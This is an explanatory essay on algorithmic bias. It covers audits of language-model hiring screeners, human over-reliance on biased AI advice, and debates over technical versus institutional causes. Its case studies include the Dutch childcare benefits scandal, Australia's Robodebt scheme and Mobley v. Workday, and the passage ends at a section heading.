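*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated the design of the 108-company audit with language models in place of employers. The researchers gave 14 models pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, based on 6,006 real job adverts. The researchers also compared men with women for 13 of the models.

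| Who screened the applicants | Lead of white over Black names (points) | Lead of men over women (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Large US employers | 2.1 | No clear gap |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The oldest model favoured white names as much as employers did. (Gao and colleagues say its gap was larger than the employers' gap, but they put the latter at 1.6 points, while Kline and colleagues report 2.1.) Every newer model either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black names by up to 3 points.

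This is good evidence that a model can be less biased against Black applicants than the average large employer. It is weaker evidence of a trend, since only one of the 14 models dates from 2023. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training overcorrected and reversed the original bias before newer models approached neutrality, but they didn't test this explanation. The task was also simpler than real screening, since the models were given a job title instead of a full description and could answer only "yes" or "no".

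A small average gap can hide how often a name changes the outcome. GPT-3.5 gave different answers to the two candidates in 1,396 pairs (5.8% of the total), favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The reported gap of 2.1% is the difference between those two counts, 510, as a share of all pairs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the name changed the outcome in about 15% of pairs, although the average gap was only 3 points. In many of these cases the model may have been reacting to a particular name rather than to race, but either way an applicant could be rejected because of their name.

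Other audits have found larger gaps, partly because they used a different test. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) made 22 models choose between two matched CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. All of them chose the woman more often. When the models rated each CV separately, women's advantage was negligible. A forced choice magnifies a slight preference because the model has to pick someone and little else distinguishes the candidates. Many models also tended to choose whichever candidate was listed first.

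The kind of model also matters. Some screening tools use a language model to convert each CV and job description into a list of numbers, then rank the CVs by how closely their numbers match the job's. Brookings describes an audit of such tools that found serious discrimination, especially against Black men. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on three such models and examined the top-ranked tenth of CVs. When White and Black men competed for high-status jobs, the models favoured the White men 83.5% of the time. Near-identical CVs get near-identical scores, so a tiny difference linked to a name can decide who reaches the top tenth. Developers have also put much more effort into making chatbots give acceptable answers than into correcting bias in these numerical comparisons.

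Race and sex can also interact. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises an audit which found that five chatbot-style models scored women higher than comparable men but Black men lower. An audit of only sex or only race would miss part of this pattern.

### Gaps within occupations

Opposite biases in different occupations can also cancel out. *Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, examined how AI writes and screens CVs. It grew out of a project by Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers assigned each applicant's sex at random, had six models write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, and then had models score the CVs and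 suggest pay.

The average gap in screening scores between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some occupations dominated by men and at an advantage in some dominated by women. Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI researcher quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. An audit could find a bias for or against women depending on whether it used more adverts for nurses or for engineers.

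The differences were small, about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. But many applicants may score close to the cut-off, where a small difference can decide whether they pass. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman was 4.8 percentage points less likely than a man to get through the first screen. The same model would favour a woman applying to be a nurse, but this does not help a woman who wants to be an engineer.

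Human employers behave in much the same way. Diana Galos and Alexander Coppock (2023) reanalysed hiring experiments from many countries, whose results had seemed to conflict on whether employers favour men or women. They found that employers tended to favour men in male-dominated occupations and women in female-dominated ones. The models therefore seem to have reproduced an existing human pattern. Nobody gave human recruiters the same CVs, so it is unclear whether the models' bias is larger or smaller than theirs.

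The study also found that asking the models to be neutral made little difference to this bias. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, which replaced a small bias with a much larger one. Developers can retrain a model, but most employers can change only the wording of a request, so this result counts against the idea that algorithms are easy for employers to correct.

### Covert cues

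Developers can train a model to ignore a name or a stated sex, but a CV may contain subtler clues. In the PNAS study, a program could still identify the assigned sex of 81% of the AI-written CVs after the researchers removed direct references to sex, because the models had described men and women in different language. An applicant who asks a chatbot to polish a CV may add such clues without noticing, and the employer's model could then react to them.

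*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) varies these two kinds of clue independently. When only names and pronouns differed, the models recommended salaries $63 higher for men than for women, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true difference could be zero or favour women. When the name stayed the same but the CV contained descriptions associated with men instead of women, the recommended salary rose by $589, with a likely range of $307 to $885. An audit that varied only names would have missed this effect. A model may be right to respond to such descriptions if they contain relevant information about a candidate, but an employer would need evidence that they do.

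Dialect can reveal race in a similar way. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several models texts with the same meaning in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about their writers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted them 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English.

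When asked directly about Black people, the same models mostly gave favourable descriptions. But the stereotypes they applied to the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since the 1930s. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said openly but left the hidden prejudice in place. These models are now old. Hofmann and colleagues also compared them with people's stated stereotypes, not with recruiters or jurors who read the same texts. However, people who would never express a prejudice in a survey may still act on one when they hear an accent.

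### When a file says little

Models seem to rely more on group labels when they have less information about the person. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions as school counsellors, such as whether a student should aim for a good university. They described each student with one of 14 labels, such as "low-income" or "Asian female", or only as "a student". They also varied how much other information the models had about the student, and collected 243,000 answers on a scale from 1 to 4.

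Class had the largest effect. When the model was given only the label and asked about plans after graduation, it rated low-income students 0.59 points below an unlabelled student and affluent students 0.39 points above. The average bias across all groups was 0.19 points when the description was vague and 0.07 when it included concrete facts such as grades and attendance.

The models share some human biases but not others. Like the models, teachers tend to expect less of poorer students and more of Asian ones. But the models rated Black girls 0.37 points higher than an unlabelled student when recommending colleges, whereas earlier research found that teachers underestimate Black students. When a description was vague and unflattering, the models rated nearly every labelled group above the unlabelled student, as if the label excused the poor report. Adamczyk and colleagues took the human patterns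 from earlier research rather than asking real counsellors the same questions, so they can compare the direction of the biases but not their size.

### Whether human review protects people

Many employers and regulators rely on human reviewers to catch a model's bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They tested this safeguard in an experiment with 528 Americans and 1,526 screening decisions.

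Participants read five CVs and chose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were White, and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded decisions in which a participant chose him. Each remaining decision therefore included two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose two White candidates.

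| Advice from the simulated AI | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Even-handed | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Recommended only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

People chose fairly evenly without AI but followed biased advice in whichever direction it leaned. When the bias was moderate, their choices did not differ detectably from the AI's recommendations. When it was extreme, they resisted slightly but still followed the advice about 90% of the time for high-status jobs. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were influenced by some of it.

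Real recruiters might do better, because the task gave participants little reason to object. The candidates were about equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse one. Each participant also saw only one set of extreme recommendations, whereas a recruiter might notice a pattern over several months. The participants came from a website that pays people to take part in research, and no one's job was at stake. Without AI, employers may also be less fair than these participants were, since the 108-company audit found discrimination in real hiring.

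Wilson and colleagues also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with words and pictures suggesting high or low status. Many companies use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test before screening CVs were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, but this was a trend, and no individual comparison was statistically significant. Taking the test seemed to change which groups people favoured, but the researchers found no clear sign that it made them less likely to follow the AI.

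Recruiters may not realise how much AI influences them. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States who had used generative AI at work. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI was writing job requirements, drafting the criteria for judging interviews and summarising what candidates had said. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the recruiter still makes the decision, but without knowing about that answer. Many of the recruiters also felt they had to use AI, because of pressure from managers or because applicants were using it. Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of the 22 volunteers, whose views may therefore not be typical, and the interviews can't show how often AI changed who was hired.

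A simple calculation shows when a reviewer helps. Suppose recruiters working alone have a gap of *h* points between two groups, the AI has a gap of *a* points, and recruiters follow the AI in a share *w* of cases, regardless of the applicant's group. If they decide the other cases as they would have done alone, the overall gap is

*wa* + (1 − *w*)*h*

If recruiters favour white applicants by 2.1 points and the AI favours them by 5, recruiters who follow the AI half the time will favour white applicants by about 3.6 points. That gap is smaller than with the AI alone, but larger than with no AI. If the AI instead favours Black applicants by 1.0 point and recruiters follow it two thirds of the time, the two biases roughly cancel out. The average then looks fair, although some applicants still lose out because of their race.

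The formula fails if people follow the AI more readily for one group than for another. Suppose a model recommends half of white applicants and half of Black applicants, and recruiters accept every recommendation for a white applicant but overrule one in ten for Black applicants. They will invite 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a gap of five percentage points that was absent from the model's recommendations. Something similar happened in Kentucky, which introduced bail risk scores with a recommended decision for each risk level. The economist Alex Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to overrule recommendations of leniency for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

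### When AI reduces prejudice

Replacing people with a model is most likely to reduce prejudice when the people are seriously biased and the model learns from something other than their opinions. Both conditions held for bail, but the second is harder to meet in hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) compared screening methods on past applications to a large US company. A conventional model trained on past results chose applicants who were more likely to be hired than those the company's recruiters had chosen, but it selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A second model gave a bonus to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, which helped people from backgrounds the company had rarely interviewed. The applicants it chose were also more likely to be hired than the recruiters' choices, and they were more diverse.

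The second model's exploration therefore improved both outcomes, and it could also help prevent new biases. But success still meant being hired by the company after an interview, so human judgement influenced the label.

Models are less likely to help when files contain little information, as in the school-counselling study, or when an institution checks only an overall average. Carrasco Farré recommends auditing hiring tools occupation by occupation. Audits should also vary both names and writing style, and employers should repeat them whenever the vendor changes the model, since Gao and colleagues found opposite biases in models from the same company. Audits that use invented applications can't reveal every effect, however. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Rau and Rilke, 2026) suggests that language models may affect hiring most by changing who decides to apply.

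When AI only advises staff, the fairness of the final decisions depends on whether its advice is fairer than their own judgement and whether they follow it equally for everyone. An employer can check this by having recruiters record their own choice before they see the AI's, then comparing how often they overrule it for each group. If a company's recruiters already treat applicants alike, a biased model has no prejudice to correct, and recruiters who trust it will probably pass on its bias.

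## Does the harm start in technology or in culture and institutions?

When recruiters follow a biased model, the employer can blame the vendor that built it, and the vendor can blame the recruiters whose past decisions it was trained on. The remedy depends on the cause. Better data won't help much if the problem is the model's design, and if managers would misuse any tool, improving the model won't help much either.

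Scholars give four main answers. Some hold that models reflect an unequal world, and others that designers add their own bias. Some think nobody can judge a tool without considering the setting in which people use it. Others argue that technology enforces old hierarchies while appearing neutral.

### Models as mirrors

The law professor Sandra Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) that prediction reflects the past because it assumes the future will resemble it. If police have arrested members of one group more often, an accurate forecast of arrests will be higher for that group. A judge who relies on experience makes the same kind of prediction less precisely, so replacing an algorithm with a judge's hunches still carries past disparities forward but makes them harder to see.

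Mayson illustrates the difficulty with two imaginary groups of ten defendants. Police will rearrest three people in group A and two in group B. A risk tool flags four people in group A and two in group B, and half of those it flags in each group are later rearrested. A flagged person is therefore equally likely to be rearrested in either group. But among the people who are not rearrested, the tool wrongly flags two of seven in group A (29%) and one of eight in group B (12.5%). When groups have different rearrest rates, a realistic tool can't treat them equally on every measure.

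Forcing equality on one measure can do damage elsewhere. Mayson describes a study in which the criminologist Richard Berk adjusted juvenile records so that a tool would predict rearrest for violence equally often for Black and white teenagers. The tool then missed 92% of these rearrests among white teenagers and 98% among Black ones. Most violent crime involves people of the same race, so Black victims would probably have suffered more of the harm from these errors.

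Mayson still thinks risk tools can do harm. Most tools described as predicting crime actually predict arrest, which is a poor proxy because most crimes never lead to one and police may treat groups differently. If no data fairly represent serious crime, she thinks courts have no basis for predicting it. If the data are fair, she would respond to risk by offering people support where possible instead of locking them up.

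The mirror metaphor is imperfect because models sometimes enlarge what they reflect, and because people choose what a model reflects. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?*, an essay that applies the metaphor to AI in general, describes a voice recognition model trained mostly on audiobooks, which may struggle with accents. Society contains plenty of accents, so the model reflects a developer's choice of recordings rather than society itself. Mayson in effect accepts that such choices matter when she asks courts to think harder about which event a tool should predict.

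### Bias that designers add

In June 2020 someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns blurry portraits into sharp ones, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He added that the same system, trained on pictures from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that researchers can't attribute the harms of AI to biased datasets alone.

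The two were closer on the facts than they seemed in the quarrel. As The Gradient recounts, LeCun went on to list five sources of bias, including a model's structure, its objective and how people deploy it. He maintained that data were the main source in modern systems, because these learn from raw images rather than from features that engineers pick by hand. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that this framing takes responsibility away from the designer.

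PULSE provides evidence for both sides. Many different sharp faces look the same once blurred. PULSE searches the faces that another program, StyleGAN, can generate until it finds one that matches the blurry picture. According to *Image Resolution in Black and White*, PULSE's creators blamed unbalanced training data, and after they trained it on a more diverse collection, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%. But the artist Mario Klingemann kept the same StyleGAN model and started the search from different random points. The AI Incident Database reports that he got more varied faces from the same picture of Obama, including more that weren't white. His results suggest that the search method mattered as well as the data, though a few pictures from an artist aren't a systematic test.

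A more careful experiment kept the data fixed and changed the model. Developers often compress a model to run on a phone, for instance by deleting most of its internal numbers. Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and compared them with networks that had lost 95% of these numbers. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the new errors were spread unevenly. The table converts the relative changes they report into error rates.

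| Error | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors, younger people | 5.2% | 6.2% |
| All errors, older people | 5.7% | 7.8% |
| Dark-haired men labelled blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Dark-haired women labelled blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

"Dark-haired" here means anyone without blond hair. Hooker and colleagues stress that the rate at which the model wrongly labelled men as blond rose by about half, while the rate for women rose by 6%. They link this to the rarity of blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training pictures. The result for sex is less clear than it sounds, because the compressed model also missed many more blond women, and total errors grew by about a quarter for both sexes. The result for age is clearer. Either way, an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would not have seen the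 change in how errors were distributed among groups.

Where the harm starts matters for choosing a remedy. Hooker (2021) points out in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that changing a model's design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. But design usually produces bias by acting on an imbalance already in the data. In the experiments with inverted pictures, models trained on perfectly balanced groups created no bias. A better design also can't correct labels that record recruiters' prejudice.

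### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Stinson (2022) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper named after a slogan from British student protests, that an algorithm can be biased when the word means a set of rules for performing a particular task. Some AI researchers think it makes no sense to ask whether the harm starts in the algorithm, because an algorithm is mathematics and mathematics can't be biased. Stinson replies that people use the word for different things. A piece of mathematics can hardly be called biased, but "algorithm" can also mean a whole decision system, such as a police force's use of face recognition, which obviously can be. Stinson's definition falls between these two.

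Whether alphabetical order causes harm depends on the task. It is a harmless way to divide people into queues at a conference. But Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes in 2020, then couldn't hire teachers fast enough. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. In US census data, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people. The boards' data contained no errors, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

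Stinson also discusses a standard method for sorting data into clusters, which can neglect a small group even when the data are accurate. Suppose a health service wants to place two clinics. Five hundred people live in each of two towns 10 km apart, and ten people live in a village 10 km beyond the second town. If the service minimises total travel, it will put a clinic in each town, and only the villagers will have to travel, a combined 100 km. If it minimises the longest journey, it will put one clinic in the first town and the other halfway between the second town and the village. Nobody will then travel more than 5 km, but the combined total will rise to 2,550 km. The map is accurate in both cases, but each rule involves a judgement about whose journeys count.

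The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson similarly argued in 2020 that programs and people can be biased in the same way. Someone may never think "old people are bad with computers" and still assume that an older colleague can't use one. The bias is a habit of drawing a certain conclusion from certain features. A program that judges each new person by the most similar past cases can work the same way, even if no line of its code mentions age. Deleting age from the data may not help, because other features can stand in for it. Stinson objects that Johnson considers only biased datasets, which leaves open whether the program's rules can also be at fault.

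In both arguments, "biased" describes a pattern of results, so neither implies that a program is prejudiced as a person is. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. Street Bump, a phone app that detected bumps in the road and reported them for repair, tended to favour wealthy districts, where more people had smartphones. We can locate that bias in how the app collected data without knowing whether its designers were careless.

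### Tools and their settings

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that engineers are mistaken to try to build a fair model at all, because fairness is a property of a court or a workplace, of which a model is only one part. The paper describes five "traps" for designers who leave out the rest.

| Trap | How designers fall into it | Example |
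|---|---|---|
| Framing | They leave out the people who act on the output | A guarantee about a bail score fails when judges follow the score only some of the time |
| Portability | They move a tool or a definition of fairness to a different setting | A measure of error that suits CV screening ends up in criminal justice, where mistakes have other costs |
| Formalism | They reduce fairness to a formula | A developer treats the four-fifths rule as the whole law, although courts go on to ask whether a test relates to the job |
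| Ripple effect | They ignore how a tool changes behaviour and values | Risk scores at sentencing draw judges towards preventing future crime and away from rehabilitation |
| Solutionism | They never ask whether to use technology | A court buys a tool to predict missed hearings without asking whether defendants miss them because they are poor |

Judges in Kentucky overruled lenient bail-score recommendations more often for Black defendants. This fits the framing trap, because an engineer who tested only the scores could not have found the disparity.

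It is hard to know how far back to trace the cause of a harm. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked women down. According to an essay published by Tech Policy Press, the fault might have lain in the training data, the decision to ignore sex, the exclusion of women from the technology industry or the belief that an algorithm can be fair. The essay concludes that we don't so much "locate" problems as create them by how we choose to understand failures.

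Technology can be one source of the harm even when culture and institutions also contribute. If engineers retrain a model on different data and its bias shrinks, the original data were one cause of that bias. Selbst and colleagues accept that nobody can model an entire society, but they advise designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge who reads a system's score, when they assess whether the system is fair.

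### Hierarchy behind a neutral appearance

In 2013, UN Women ran advertisements showing the sexist phrases that Google's search box suggested when people began typing sentences about women. Noble (2018), in *Algorithms of Oppression*, finds the campaign troubling because it treats search as a reflection of users' beliefs. This implies that the problem lies with users rather than the search engine, and that results rank highly simply because they are popular.

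Google's actions support her. In 2011, the top result for "black girls" was a pornographic website. By August 2012, after Google updated its ranking method, pornography was no longer the top result. Society can hardly have changed that much in a year, so the earlier results depended at least partly on how Google ranked pages and what it was willing to leave in place.

Benjamin (2019), in *Race After Technology*, extends the argument beyond search. She argues that automation can hide, speed up and deepen discrimination even without racist programmers scheming in secret, while seeming neutral or even kind compared with the racism of the past. She calls this the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that segregated the American South.

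Part of this argument can be tested. If technology has extra influence because it seems neutral, people should follow the same advice more readily when they think it comes from a machine. They did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces.

The broader claim about hierarchy is harder to test, because a determined critic could fit almost any outcome into it. Stinson describes a stricter version by the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner, who call a thing oppressive only if it is biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, was partly caused by that system, and helps to keep it going.

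Stinson applies these conditions to the grades that British pupils received in 2020, when their exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The authorities used a model that tied each pupil's grades closely to their school's past results. If nobody at a school had ever earned the top grade, no pupil there could get it. On average, pupils at private schools gained and those at state schools in poor districts lost, and some of those who lost out were denied university places. The bias therefore favoured pupils with class privilege and helped to preserve that privilege. It is less certain that class privilege also caused the design, but Stinson thinks it likely, arguing that the designers failed to imagine a brilliant pupil at a weak school.

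Some tools don't meet the conditions. Several recent language models treated Black and white names alike or slightly favoured Black ones, and courts using the bail algorithm could have jailed fewer people of every race. Noble and Benjamin don't claim that every program is worse than the people it replaces, so neither result refutes them. But the results do mean that the direction of a tool's bias should be measured rather than assumed.

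### How an accurate tool can enlarge its users' bias

A tool can also increase discrimination without being biased itself. *Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023) shows this with a simple economic model of lending. A program predicts each applicant's risk of default, with random errors that don't favour either group. A loan officer then adds a penalty to the predicted risk of minority applicants, out of dislike or a mistaken belief, and refuses anyone whose total is above a cutoff.

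In symbols, the officer refuses a loan when

*Y* + *ε* + *μ* > *λ*

where *Y* is the applicant's true risk, *ε* is the program's random error, *μ* is the penalty (zero for white applicants) and *λ* is the cutoff. A better program makes the typical size of *ε*, its standard deviation *σ*, smaller.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.50 and the penalty is 0.10, so that minority applicants need a predicted risk of 0.40 or less. A minority applicant with a true risk of 0.45 deserves a loan by the bank's own standard, but she will get one only if the program happens to underestimate her risk by at least 0.05. Khan calls people who get loans this way "saved by randomness", and there are fewer of them when the program is more precise.

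| True risk | Refused with a noisy program (*σ* = 0.20): white, minority | Refused with a precise program (*σ* = 0.05): white, minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 16%, 31% | 0%, 2% | Falls from 15 to 2 points |
| 0.45 | 40%, 60% | 16%, 84% | Grows from 20 to 68 points |
| 0.60 | 69%, 84% | 98%, 100% | Falls from 15 to 2 points |

The precise program nearly eliminates discrimination against minority applicants who are clearly safe or clearly risky, because the officer's penalty no longer changes their outcome. Applicants in between become worse off, because the program no longer makes the random errors that sometimes offset the penalty.

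The total effect depends on how many applicants have a risk in the middle of the range. If 60% have a risk of 0.45 and the rest are split equally between 0.30 and 0.60, the average gap grows from about 18 to 42 points. If only 10% have a risk of 0.45, the gap falls from about 15 to 9 points.

In the first case, the program has no bias to remove, so the bank would have to limit the officer's discretion or change the officer's attitude. Someone who compared the bank's decisions before and after it bought the program could still easily conclude that the program was prejudiced.

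Khan's paper is a preliminary draft with no data from real lenders, and it assumes that the officer's penalty stays the same when the program improves. That assumption may be right for a while, since officers often don't know how a program works or find out how refused applicants would have fared. Over time, an officer whose prejudice comes from a mistaken belief might learn to trust good predictions and reduce the penalty, but one who dislikes minority applicants would not have that reason to change.

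### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a risk model trained on past applications to score new ones, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The officials did not know why an application had scored highly.

Once parents were selected, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's allowance if they had made a small mistake or couldn't document part of their own contribution. A family that had received €10,000 might have to repay all of it over a few hundred euros. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October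 2019.

The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents, many of whom fell deep into debt. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. That December, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned in January 2021.

A better model would have removed part of the harm. If it had not used nationality, foreign parents would probably have faced fewer checks, though low income or other details could still have served as a proxy for nationality. But a more accurate model could also have made things worse. Suppose 50 families in 1,000 have made small mistakes and officials have time to check 50 files. A crude model might find 15 of these families, while a perfect one would find all 50. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the perfect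 model would ruin 35 more families, because accuracy would make a harsh practice more effective, as with Khan's loan officer.

People also selected some of the victims without the model. A special anti-fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to large numbers of their customers, including parents who had done nothing wrong.

A better institution could have prevented most of the damage even with the flawed model. If officials had told parents which document was missing and reclaimed only the overpayment, an unjustified check would have caused a family some worry and lost time. Checking foreigners more often because they were foreign would still have been wrong. The model's design therefore explains much of who came under suspicion, but suspicion was so destructive because of the law and how it was enforced.

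### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme caused harm on a similar scale without AI. From 2015 the government compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. Welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for the year. If someone didn't supply payslips, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

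An example with simplified payment rules shows the error. A student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and correctly receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, which makes them A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she appears to have been entitled to only A$200 a fortnight. The government then demands that she repay A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

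Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings but not for those who move in and out of work, who are also the people likely to need benefits for part of a year. The error therefore fell mostly on casual workers and others with irregular incomes, and this didn't require anyone to dislike them.

Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials sometimes averaged welfare recipients' incomes to estimate debts, but staff checked the cases. The scheme removed most of these checks and made recipients prove they didn't owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people. In November 2019, it conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was invalid. In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that government lawyers had warned of the legal problem in 2014,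 before the scheme began.

Better technology would have helped more here than in the Netherlands. A system with correct fortnightly earnings would not have produced these false debts. A machine-learning model that estimated the fortnightly figures would have made fewer errors than simple averaging, but the debts would still have rested on estimates where the law required evidence. A better institution could have used the crude calculation safely by asking people about their earnings before sending any bills.

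Mayson's mirror doesn't fit this case well, because averaging produced income figures that had never been true. Stinson's account of a rule that suits one task but not another fits better. Selbst and colleagues' argument does too, since the same arithmetic did little harm while staff had to check it. Benjamin's point about neutral appearances also applies, because a precise figure in an official letter probably persuaded many people that they owed the money.

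### Who is legally responsible

In both scandals, the government ran the system and enforced its results, so there was little doubt about who should be held responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign in hiring because one company usually builds the tool and another uses it.

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

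In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday proceed. US discrimination law covers employers' agents, and she ruled that Workday could count as one if employers had given it their traditional job of rejecting candidates, as Mobley alleged. She dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim that the software had an unjustified disparate impact. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, which Workday denies.

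On this reasoning, a vendor can't escape liability merely because its customers chose the tool, and employers remain liable for their own decisions. Disparate-impact claims depend on results, so a court doesn't need to decide whether a bias began in data, design or culture.

The federal government has been withdrawing its support for that doctrine. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and in September the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that relied on it. The Justice Department went further in June 2026 with its opinion against the 1978 guidelines. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so an order to agencies can't abolish it. Without the agencies' help, people like Mobley have to find the evidence themselves, which is hard for an applicant who has never seen the model.

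The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for preventing bias between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. It classifies many systems for hiring, credit, public benefits and criminal justice as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their training data for bias, document how the systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use them must follow the instructions, assign competent people to supervise them and monitor how they perform. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

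These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the EU has since postponed the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits.

The Dutch risk model would probably fall under the Act, because it learned from data and helped officials decide whose benefits to examine. The Act would not have changed the all-or-nothing recovery of the money. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, since its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

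## How do analysts tell technical causes from social ones?

The Dutch tax office's model flagged foreign parents as suspicious, and an all-or-nothing rule left flagged parents in debt. To find out how much each cause contributed to a harm like this, an analyst changes one cause, holds the others fixed and checks whether the harm shrinks. Each test also tries out a remedy, so its result is useful even to people who disagree about who is to blame.

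*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates the difference between technical and social causes with two imaginary projects. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses them more often in women. She suspects that it has seen too few women, adds more of their records, and the model improves. A co-worker builds a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs and notices that it rates women lower. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes. His labels are ratings by people who marked women down, so the added data contain the same prejudice. Both models seemed to have the same problem, and the difference in cause became clear only when more data improved one and not the other.

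A remedy can also work without removing the cause. If recruiters' prejudice produces a hiring gap between men and women, a quota can close it, but this doesn't show the lack of a quota caused it. To test a suspected cause, analysts need to change the cause itself, not just offset its effects.

Analysts also need to measure the harm, which may differ from the gap between groups. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, discuss a tool that estimates the risk of lung cancer. The recommended threshold for a scan is a risk of 2%, where the expected benefits begin to outweigh harms such as unnecessary biopsies. In one set of trial data, 74% of Black people, 62% of white people and 35% of Asian people were above that threshold. To scan every group at the white rate, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2% for Asian people and raise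 it to about 2.6% for Black people. This would close the gap, but some Black people would miss a useful scan and some Asian people would have one they were better off without.

### Changing what a model predicts

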